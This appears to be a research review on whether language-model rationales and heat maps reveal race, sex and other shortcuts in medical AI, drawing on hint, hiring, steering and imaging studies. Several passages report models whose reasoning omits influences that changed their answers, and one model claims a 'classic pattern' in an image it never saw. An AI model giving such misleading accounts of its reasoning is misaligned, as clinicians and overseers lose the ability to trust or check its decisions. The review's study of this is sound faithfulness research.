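In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues warn against treating a reasoning trace as an explanation of the model. They found that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers they sampled did so. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava reply that studies of planted hints wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and any short text must leave most of it out, so a trace can omit the hint and still report part of what drove the answer.

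To test this, they gave three small models hints of several kinds. The usual method classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then used mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let P be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(with the hint, original trace) − P(without the hint, original trace)

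indirect effect = P(without the hint, trace written under the hint) − P(without the hint, original trace)

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model continues from a trace it wrote with the hint present, but without seeing the hint itself. For the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The hint had therefore changed the answer by changing the reasoning, even though the traces did not mention the professor.

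That is good evidence that traces affect the answer, but it doesn't help a reader find a shortcut. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, it shows causal but not explanatory faithfulness. Suppose a model reads that a patient with chest pain is a woman, writes three sentences about anxiety and concludes that she is having a panic attack. Those sentences may have produced the diagnosis, but a clinician who read them would not learn that the model would have written about the heart if the patient had been a man.

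Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and calculated how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 traces and the professor hint, this happened close to 90% of the time for one model. They argue that the model can report the hint and that a single trace is often incomplete. But whenever the mention rate is above zero, the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts. If every trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces will include at least one mention about 90% of the time (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89), but a clinician normally reads only one trace. For the other two kinds of hint, extra traces made little difference in the small models.

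Their own scorer was poor. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. They repeated two of their other tests on traces containing none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Bhowal and colleagues ran a medical version of the mediation test in July 2026. They took rationales that two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, had written about radiology images and changed one clinical detail in each, such as whether a finding was present. If the answer depends on the rationale, it should change to match. When the researchers inserted the altered text as though the model had just written it, the answer changed to match in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. Rewording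 a rationale without changing its content changed at most 3.3% of answers.

The models responded much less to changes between left and right. Even when the altered text was presented as the model's own, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the change in only 17.2% of cases and MedGemma's in 47.4%, though these figures come from only 29 and 38 cases, respectively.

The test shows that the models' answers depend on the text before them, but this may be a weaker finding than it sounds. LLaVA-Med's rationales averaged fewer than 11 words, and one of them read "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". Reversing a sentence like that almost amounts to giving the model the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues checked for this problem in their recolored photographs. On 50 questions with misleading cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 30 right when given a rationale it had written without the cues, and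 38 when given only the answer from that earlier run. When they deleted the answer from the rationale and left the rest, the model got one question right.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, takes a more practical view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It considers complete faithfulness a very high bar and compares the reasoning trace to a scratchpad that a model uses when a task requires memory or planning. If a model cannot complete a task without writing down intermediate steps, a monitor can learn something from those steps.

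In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave 11 models simple hints, which stated the answer outright, and complex hints, which required the model to compute it. The models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain and often did not disclose it, but they followed the complex hints hardly more often than chance. The rate at which models followed simple hints without disclosing it was 3 percentage points above the rate expected without a hint for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 points above it for GPT-5.5.

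The model can use a patient's race or sex, like a simple hint, without working anything out, so METR's argument offers little reassurance about demographic shortcuts.

Models' reasoning can also be unfaithful when no cue has been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time.

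Zaman and Srivastava do not dispute that it is useful to test whether a model reports an influence the researchers know about, as the usual method does, but they object to calling this faithfulness. Their evidence refutes the claim that any trace that omits a cue has no bearing on the answer. It does not refute the narrower claim that a cue's absence from a rationale is weak evidence that the cue had no effect, which matters more for clinicians.

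### Race and gender in hiring

Hiring experiments are closer to the medical problem, because the cue is a person's race or gender and the decision requires no written reasoning. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral which job applicants to interview, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a different race or gender.

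Karvonen and Marks found no bias in a simple version of a hiring task. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates could also increase the bias, which always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought* describes how they checked more than 1,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet and found no sign of the bias in the reasoning.

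Race and gender left most of the 1,000 decisions unchanged, so only a minority of the rationales omitted something that swayed the answer. If the gap was 12 percentage points throughout, race and gender changed roughly 120 decisions, and finding no mention in 120 cases would suggest a mention rate below about 3%. If the typical gap was 5 points, they changed about 50 decisions, and the rate could be as high as 6%. Both figures are far below most of the mention rates for planted hints.

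Karvonen and Marks suggest two reasons for the difference. A model can make a yes-or-no decision about a résumé in a single pass through its network and write a justification afterwards. It may also avoid some topics more strongly than others, so that it readily mentions a professor's hint but not an applicant's race. They leave open whether the model has internal information about its bias that it could report.

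*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five language models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6. Biased answers therefore often followed reasoning that showed little bias, and checking the reasoning for biased language would not reliably identify them.

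## When race or sex changes a medical answer, does the rationale say so?

Ahsan and Wallace studied race in a medical decision, whereas the hint experiments used artificial cues in medical questions and the hiring experiments tested race and gender outside medicine. They searched the models' reasons for any mention of race and found none, even though their intervention had changed most of the answers. The strength of this evidence depends on how the intervention changed the answers.

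### Finding and amplifying a race feature

The models were the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. A language model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, which is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a combination of many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Ahsan and Wallace used existing autoencoders that give about 16,000 features for the middle layer of each model.

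They found the race feature in three steps:

1. They ran the discharge summaries of Black and white adults from a Boston hospital through the model, and recorded how strongly each feature responded at its peak in each summary.
2. They trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from these peaks, with a penalty that forces it to rely on few features.
3. They took the feature to which the classifier gave the most weight.

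In both models, this feature responds to the term "African-American". By itself, it separated Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the feature must also respond to other things. These include conditions more common in Black patients, such as preterm labor and high blood pressure in pregnancy, as well as incarceration, gunshot wounds, fights with the police and cocaine. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI.

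They then gave each Gemma model 500 summaries of hospital stays and amplified the feature as the model read and answered:

new activation = old activation + α × strongest activation of any feature

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers used the belligerence prompt, which asks for the patient's race, then a yes or no, then the reasons. For comparison, they did the same with a feature that responds to white patients.

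| Model | Feature amplified | Change in share of "yes" answers | Outputs naming that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +51 points | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −1 point | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +9 points | 100% |

Finally, they searched both models' explanations for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. Amplifying the Black feature had changed at least 255 of the smaller model's 500 answers and 400 of the larger model's, so the true mention rate is unlikely to be much above 1%.

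### How much the missing race terms prove

The keyword search found no demographic reasons, although such searches usually count too many. It could still have missed an indirect reference, such as one to the patient's "background".

The line about race further complicates matters, because a model that has just written "Race: African American" might leave race out of its reasons as already stated. But the model wrote that line immediately before answering, so race was available to cite. A clinician reading the output would see the patient's race and the answer, but no stated connection between them.

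Ahsan and Wallace call the explanations chains of thought, but the models wrote them after answering. The experiment therefore tested only whether the models could describe what had influenced their answers. Reasoning written before the answer might have mentioned race more often, although the hiring experiments give little reason to expect it.

The researchers may have amplified more than race, which is a harder problem. Incarceration, gunshot wounds and fights with the police are all connected with violence, so a feature that responds to them could make a patient of any race seem belligerent. The larger model's results are weak evidence of this. Its share of "yes" answers rose by 80 points, but it named the patient as Black in only 78% of outputs, so at least a few patients received a "yes" without that label.

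The white feature is too poor a comparison to settle the matter. The researchers found no middle-layer feature that responded only to white people, because the candidates also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". They instead used a feature from a later layer, where changing a feature affects less of the model's computation. In the larger model, they also needed an α 15 times as high. A feature for violence unrelated to race would have been a more useful control.

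The researchers chose α on a separate set of 100 summaries to get the most "yes" answers without garbling the text. The rises of 51 and 80 points therefore show how much this feature can change the answer. A patient's race would presumably have a much smaller effect in ordinary use.

The rationales are flawed whether the influence was race, an association between race and crime, or crime alone. The influence was strong enough to reverse most answers, yet the example that the researchers print attributes the new answer to stress, anxiety and medication. The experiment shows that a small model can leave a large influence out of its reasons, but not how often models do so when a note simply states the patient's race.

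### Switching the race features off

Ahsan and Wallace also tried to reduce bias by switching off the race feature. They began with a simple task, having the model invent 500 patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Prompt warning against stereotypes | Race feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
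| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off a single feature worked better than the warning for all three conditions. The researchers had picked conditions that strongly activate the feature, which probably helped.

They then inserted either "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical copies of real notes, and recorded how much each model favored "yes" over "no" on a logarithmic scale. The smaller model favored "yes" more for Black patients by 0.15 when asked about cocaine abuse and by 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. The larger model did so by 0.51 for fibroids. If a model gave "yes" a 50% chance for a white patient, a shift of 0.15 would raise that to 54% for a Black patient, and a shift of 0.51 would raise it to 62%. On the Q-Pain cases, the smaller model was more likely to offer pain medication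 to Black patients than to white patients, and the larger model was less likely to.

The researchers switched off every feature they could identify as related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap between Black and white patients shrank by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure, and did not change in the other three tests. Switching off features in five layers instead of one worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but in the cocaine abuse test it overcorrected, so the model favored "yes" more for white patients.

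Features that responded to race accounted for almost none of the effect of writing the patient's race in the note. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks a model's information about race may be spread out and mixed with its information about medicine. If so, amplifying one feature, as in the steering experiment, does not reproduce how race normally affects an answer, and the rationales may omit different things in ordinary use than they did under amplification.

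The notes with race written in them would have been the natural place to check, but the prompts for those tests told the models to answer only "Yes" or "No". The researchers therefore have rationales for the artificial intervention but not for the realistic one.

### An audit in which most edits had no effect

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions and examined both the models' answers and their reasoning traces. Some edits changed the patient's age or sex. Others negated a symptom or reversed its severity, for example from "mild" to "severe". The audit covered 14 models, but the researchers kept traces for only the 11 open ones. The table breaks down those models' responses to 10,615 edited questions.

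| | Trace registers the edit | Trace does not register it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 2.9% | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| Answer did not change | 7.6% | 72.9% | 80.5% |
| All | 10.5% | 89.5% | 100% |

The paper's main result is the 72.9%, which Xu and colleagues call the chain-decoupling rate. In their example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

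That model ignored the edit, which is a different fault from omitting an influence from the trace. If an edit didn't change the answer, there was no influence for the trace to include. Often the answer shouldn't have changed either. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and never agreed that an edit had clearly made a different option correct. When an edit changes the patient's sex, keeping the same answer and not mentioning the change may be the right response, since an unbiased model would do that whenever sex is irrelevant.

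Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful trace should reflect a clinical change even when the answer stays the same. That seems reasonable for a negated symptom. They also distinguish a "decorative" trace, which does not drive the answer, from an unfaithful one, which misdescribes what drove it. They claim to have shown only that traces are decorative.

Cases where the answer changed are more relevant to hidden influence. The edit appeared in the trace in about 15% of these cases (2.9 of every 19.5), compared with about 9% of cases where the answer did not change. The phi coefficient for this table is about 0.07, so a reader who saw the edited fact in a trace would have learned almost nothing about whether it had changed the answer.

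Even these figures are rough, because the researchers counted an edit as registered if the trace contained the new word or, for a negated symptom, any negation. When one of them checked a sample by hand, only about half of the edits counted as registered had really been registered. A language model that judged the traces by meaning was more accurate and gave a similar decoupling rate, 74.3%, but the paper does not report the other three cells for this method.

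Many of the changed answers may also have had little to do with the content of the edit. Xu and colleagues sometimes added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's cousin traveling abroad. In all nine models with flip rates reported by type of edit, these sentences changed more answers than a new age or sex did. The median flip rate was 26% for irrelevant sentences and 14% for age and sex. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of edit applied to different questions, but it suggests that these models are sensitive to almost any change in the text.

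The audit is even less informative about demographics. It did not test race or break down the four cells by type of edit. For age and sex, it reports only how often the answer changed, which ranged from 3% for BioMistral 7B to 63% for Meditron 7B, both medical models. The age edits were also drastic, changing patients between 18 and 60 to 5, 12, 75 or 85 years old, so a model may have been right to change its answer.

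### Diagnoses from demographics alone

It is usually hard to tell how much a patient's demographics contributed to a diagnosis, because the model also has clinical evidence. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) removed that evidence by using prompts that said an image was attached when none was. The prompts described the patient by age, race and sex, and asked for a diagnosis. Three commercial models each answered 100 times for every combination of 12 patient descriptions and three kinds of image, and also with no description. They gave the diagnosis and the reasoning in separate fields of a form.

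The table shows the most common diagnosis for some of these patients, and how often the model gave it.

| Patient | Missing image | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | Chest X-ray | No diagnosis | Pneumonia, 7% |
| Black man, 32 | Chest X-ray | Sarcoidosis, 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% |
| Black woman, 32 | Chest X-ray | Sarcoidosis, 13% | Sarcoidosis, 77% |
| White man, 32 | Chest X-ray | No diagnosis | Collapsed lung, 54% |
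| White woman, 32 | Chest X-ray | No diagnosis | Sarcoidosis, 53% |
| No description | Skin mole | No diagnosis | Benign mole, 16% |
| White man, 65 | Skin mole | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% |

Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the third model, hardly ever made a diagnosis.

Chance and wording cannot explain these differences. The patient description that affected each model most shifted Claude's mix of diagnoses 10.5 times as much as rewording the prompt did, and GPT-5.4's 13.9 times as much. Demographics therefore changed many of the answers, and a faithful rationale for those answers would have to cite the patient's demographics.

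At least one response named demographics as a reason. Claude entered sarcoidosis as the diagnosis for a young Black patient and described it as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". This shows that a current model can cite demographics without being asked to discuss them. However, the "classic pattern" was false because Claude had no image. A clinician who believed the phrase would think that the X-ray supported the diagnosis.

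We can't tell from one record how often models make such disclosures. Vohra counted how often the reasoning mentioned that the image was missing, not how often it mentioned the patient's demographics. For the 65-year-old white man with a mole, Claude filled in a diagnosis in 94 responses, and the reasoning mentioned the missing image in 62 of them. For the young Black man with the missing X-ray, GPT-5.4 named a disease in 77 responses, none of which mentioned that the X-ray was missing.

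Those 62 responses show that a candid rationale may not be enough to prevent mistakes. A clinician who read the reasoning would probably discount the melanoma diagnosis, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would record it without the warning. An auditor who read only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that Claude had declined to diagnose. A separate field for whether an image was present would not have helped, because Claude answered yes in all 100 responses for this patient.

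The effect can also depend on a single word. When Vohra asked about a "skin lesion" instead of a "skin mole", Claude made no diagnosis for the older white man in any of 100 attempts. The change made little difference to GPT-5.4. It diagnosed a 65-year-old woman described as "brown" with seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth, in 62% of responses with "mole" and 65% with "lesion".

Vohra does not claim that all these diagnoses reflect bias. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, so a model that knew only the disease rates might make the same guesses. Either way, demographics replaced evidence, which is an extreme form of demographic shortcut. The setting is artificial, though, and a model given a real image may rely on demographics much less.

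### Rationales that cite details the answer did not need

A rationale can also mislead by citing a demographic detail that made no difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedQA-MM* with 302 medical questions that included an image and some background detail about the patient, such as race, sex, occupation, housing, travel or drug use. They wrote a second version of each question that removed the detail or made it neutral but kept the image, the options and the correct answer. Medical experts approved all 50 of the edits they sampled.

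Seventeen model configurations answered each version ten times. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each rationale for the original question mentioned or relied on the detail. Wang and colleagues treated a citation of the detail as harmful reliance if the model answered correctly with the detail and incorrectly without it.

| Model | Rationales citing the detail (average for the model's family) | Citations that met the test for harmful reliance |
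|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.5% | 2.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 17.5% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 47.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 47.4% | 20.4% |

MedGemma models cited the demographic detail in nearly three quarters of their rationales, but removing the detail turned a correct answer into a wrong one in fewer than 3% of the cases where the 27B model cited it. A clinician who treated every such citation as a warning would mostly get false alarms. This may be partly because the judge counted any mention as a citation, and rationales often begin by restating the case.

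Some correct answers would be lost by chance, so the higher percentages are not clear evidence of reliance. A model that answers a question correctly in 90% of runs, regardless of the background detail, will be right the first time and wrong the second in 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1). The smallest model has the highest percentage in the table, possibly because it is the least consistent. The test also misses some influence, since it ignores details that led a model to a wrong answer or from one wrong answer to another.

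For race, ethnicity and origin, 69 of 372 citations (18.5%) met the test. For sex, gender and reproductive history, 4 of 33 did. These counts are far smaller than expected from the number of runs, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at them, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They also warn against using the experiment to measure demographic bias.

The largest gap for our purposes is that they report harmful reliance only for rationales that cited the detail. These figures omit cases where a model lost a correct answer without mentioning the detail. The experiment therefore measures how often a citation is a false alarm, but not how often the detail influences an answer without appearing in the rationale.

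### Scoring explanations for stereotypes

A rationale might reveal bias without mentioning race or sex, for example by attributing a woman's chest pain to anxiety. Some researchers have therefore scored the content of explanations instead of counting mentions.

Purkayastha and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to compare each explanation written for a patient of stated race and sex against the explanation for the same case with neither stated. It flagged unsupported demographic reasoning in 3,128 of 5,400 comparisons (58%). The most common named type, with 514 cases, was an assumed link between a group and a disease. But 1,932 cases were labeled "Other", and no clinician checked any of them.

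One of their examples suggests that the judge was often reacting to the diagnosis rather than the reasons. MedGemma attributed a patient's double vision to demyelination, damage to the insulation around nerves, when the prompt added no demographics. It switched to a tumor for four of the six demographic descriptions. The judge flagged the switch for the white man and the Black woman as possibly reflecting an assumption about that group, but did not flag the same switch for the white woman or the Hispanic woman.

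The paper does not report whether flagged explanations accompanied changed answers. Across models, the two seem unrelated. MedGemma changed the fewest answers but received more flags than OpenBioLLM, which changed the most. This comparison is shaky because the models' individual rates of change average 36%, while the overall rate is 20.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) scored explanations of difficult clinical cases for gender. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the direction in which such numbers move when a sentence changes from male to female, and measured how far each explanation lay along that direction. For Arab patients, GPT-3.5 was equally accurate with two different prompts, but its explanations had different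 gender scores. Benkirane and colleagues conclude that a correct answer can rest on biased reasoning.

The score can't support that conclusion by itself, because it also responds to ordinary references to the patient. "Mother is a nurse" scores 0.26 and "father is a nurse" scores −0.08, although the job is the same. An explanation about a woman may score as more feminine just because it says "she". Scores like these can show that the wording of explanations varies with the patient, but not that the variation is related to why the model chose its answer.

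### Which cells remain almost empty

The table sorts the countable results into the four cells. In the results from Wang and colleagues, "changed" means only that a correct answer became wrong, and the ranges cover the four model families.

| Study and cue | Changed, cited | Changed, not cited | Unchanged, cited | Unchanged, not cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahsan and Wallace, race feature, 2B model | 0% | At least 51% | 0% | At most 49% |
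| Ahsan and Wallace, race feature, 9B model | 0% | At least 80% | 0% | At most 20% |
| Xu and colleagues, clinical, age and sex edits | 2.9% | 16.6% | 7.6% | 72.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, background details | 1.5–6.0% | Not reported | 16–69% | Not reported |

The record Vohra quotes belongs under "changed, cited", but without a count we can't tell how typical it is. The stereotype scores don't fit in any cell, because neither study connects an explanation's score to a change in the answer.

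The most striking evidence is for hidden influence, but it comes from an amplified feature in two small models and from an audit that pooled age and sex edits with clinical ones and did not test race. Cases in which race changed a medical answer and the rationale said so are almost unstudied here. The only examples are the 69 citations in *MedQA-MM*, some of which may be due to chance, and one response in *Hearsay*. False alarms about race are nearly as little studied, since only *MedQA-MM* counted them separately.

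None of these studies fills all four cells for race or for sex alone. Researchers could fill them for race by taking the notes to which Ahsan and Wallace added each patient's race, asking the model for reasons as well as an answer, and running both versions of each note enough times to separate the effect of race from chance.

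## Do heat maps and feature scores reveal shortcuts that text leaves out?

A written rationale can leave out what drove the model's answer. Attribution methods calculate how much each pixel, word or variable contributed to a prediction, and they also work on image classifiers and risk scores. If a hospital tag or a patient's race changed a prediction, it should in principle get a high score whether or not any text mentions it.

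### How to calculate a heat map and a Shapley value

The simplest heat map of an image comes from gradients:

1. Run the image through the network and record the score for one diagnosis.
2. For every pixel, calculate how fast that score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. Ignore whether the score would rise or fall, and color each pixel by the size of its gradient.

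Many other heat maps are variations on this method. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, in which each value covers a patch of the image, so its maps are coarser. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) shows a Grad-CAM map that covers almost an entire mole, so a dermatologist can't tell from it which features of the mole mattered.

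For medical records, a common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts a 10% risk of readmission when it knows nothing about a patient. It predicts 20% if it knows only that the patient has kidney disease, 16% if it knows only that the patient has public insurance, and 30% if it knows both. There are two possible orders, so the scores are:

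kidney disease = ½ × [(20 − 10) + (30 − 16)] = 12 points

public insurance = ½ × [(16 − 10) + (30 − 20)] = 8 points

Together, the Shapley values account for the full rise of 20 points, including the 8 points from insurance that a rationale citing only the kidney disease would leave out. With 20 variables, each score depends on 524,288 combinations of the other 19, so programs such as Kernel SHAP estimate the scores from a sample of these combinations.

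### Testing heat maps on planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested whether these methods can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. For some networks, they added one of three cues to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one case, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

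To confirm that a network relied on its cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images to the cue's class, and sound if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

They then measured how similar pairs of heat maps were, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows results for bone age with the simple gradient and with Guided Backprop, a variant that keeps only positive contributions.

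| What the researchers compared | Good result | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty network's map of an image with the cue, and a map marking only the cue | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal: faulty and sound networks' maps of images without the cue | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: faulty and sound networks' maps of images with the cue | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

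The first row shows that heat maps can confirm a visible cue if someone looks at an image that contains it. The heat maps did much worse with the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning of an unknown cue, but by their own guide, the gradient maps of the two networks were only weakly similar, so someone who had both networks might notice the difference. But a hospital that buys a finished product doesn't have a sound network to compare it with, and a map can't highlight the tag in an image that doesn't have one.

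The false alarms may be the most damaging result, because the maps often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. With the dog breeds, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it (0.76) than for the network that relied on it (0.71), so a highlighted tag was no evidence that a network used it. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested explanation methods with watermarks and lightness changes, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how useful it is for the task.

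Adebayo and colleagues also tested two methods that don't produce heat maps. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the tester defines with example images. When the researchers tested for each cue, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the faulty and sound networks looked alike. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and it could reveal a cue only if the tester started with an image that contained the cue.

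Finally, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed networks for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
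|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw explanations but no warning gave the faulty network a 3, the middle of the scale, so the heat maps raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject it. Only participants who had received a warning and saw the concept scores rejected it. The participants were judging dogs rather than patients, so clinicians reading heat maps of X-rays might do better or worse.

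### Shortcuts that heat maps helped to find

Heat maps can reveal differences between networks that perform equally well. Young, Booth and colleagues trained 30 networks to distinguish melanomas from moles and compared several with the same AUC of 0.85. One of these networks correctly classified an image of a melanoma. Another classified the same lesion as a harmless mole with 99.6% confidence, and its heat map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

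According to the researchers, a clinician could take a map that highlights something irrelevant as a warning to ignore the prediction. But even when the map highlights the lesion, that doesn't show that the network used it in a medically sensible way.

The best-known success comes from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as several teams that had reported high accuracy on chest X-rays. In their first dataset, the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from publications and websites and the others came from the NIH, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. In their second dataset, both groups came from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks reached AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from the dataset they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset.

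Heat maps showed possible reasons for the drop. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows from published figures, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a generator to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 resemble those of patients with it, and vice versa. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the markers and image borders too.

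To check that the networks relied on these cues, the researchers edited X-rays. In one test, they replaced the marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray. This raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it as much. In another test, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive X-rays. This multiplied the estimated odds of COVID-19 by more than 600, though the probability stayed below 1%.

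The heat maps were useful here because the researchers already had reason to suspect the data and could test each suspicion by editing the image. The markers were also visible, and Zech and Badgeley's team had described a similar cue two years earlier. This is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that heat maps help mainly with visible cues that someone already suspects.

Several of these checks could have missed a demographic shortcut. Networks trained to recognize a patient's sex had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on both datasets. If COVID-19 was more common in the same sex at both sets of hospitals, a network that relied on sex would do well at both, and testing it on outside data would not expose the shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee raise this possibility but don't show that their networks relied on sex.

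### Asking physicians to compare generated images

A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but not whether their color, texture or shape matters. Generated images can show both. A generator redraws an image until the classifier's output changes, and a physician then describes what differs between the two versions.

In the 2023 paper *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. For each photograph, an image generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of images, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

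The most common difference was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. In ordinary photographs, the second most common was darker skin around the lesion, which shifted all five classifiers' predictions toward "malignant". This difference appeared most often for a classifier whose training images showed only light skin.

The generated images can't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, because the generator may have changed both together. Either could disadvantage patients with dark skin. A classifier might treat dark skin itself as a warning sign, or it might respond to poor lighting and color settings, which are more common in photographs of dark skin because many cameras capture light skin better.

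The researchers directly tested one of the dermatologists' observations, that the overall pinkness of an image affected several classifiers, by shifting the colors of 20,260 images taken through a skin magnifier. As the observations predicted, making the images pinker shifted one classifier's predictions toward benign and another's toward malignant.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues think heat maps would have missed most of these differences, because the differences overlap or extend across the whole image. Their own method can also miss some, since the dermatologists could record only differences they noticed and could describe. Better image generators may make the comparison easier. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones.

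### Race and sex in X-rays

It is hard to tell from a heat map whether a network uses race because, as Gichoya and colleagues found, the signal for race has no single location, and covering the highlighted areas removes only part of it. If a map highlights the lungs, the network could be using signs of pneumonia, signs of race or both. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) raises a related problem in mammography, where a heat map can mark the lesion even though the classifier relies on something else.

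Generated images can show some of the features a classifier uses. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to recognize Black patients from chest X-rays and used a generator to change one feature at a time. More conspicuous bones made the classifier more likely to label a patient Black, while larger upper lungs or higher collarbones made it less likely to.

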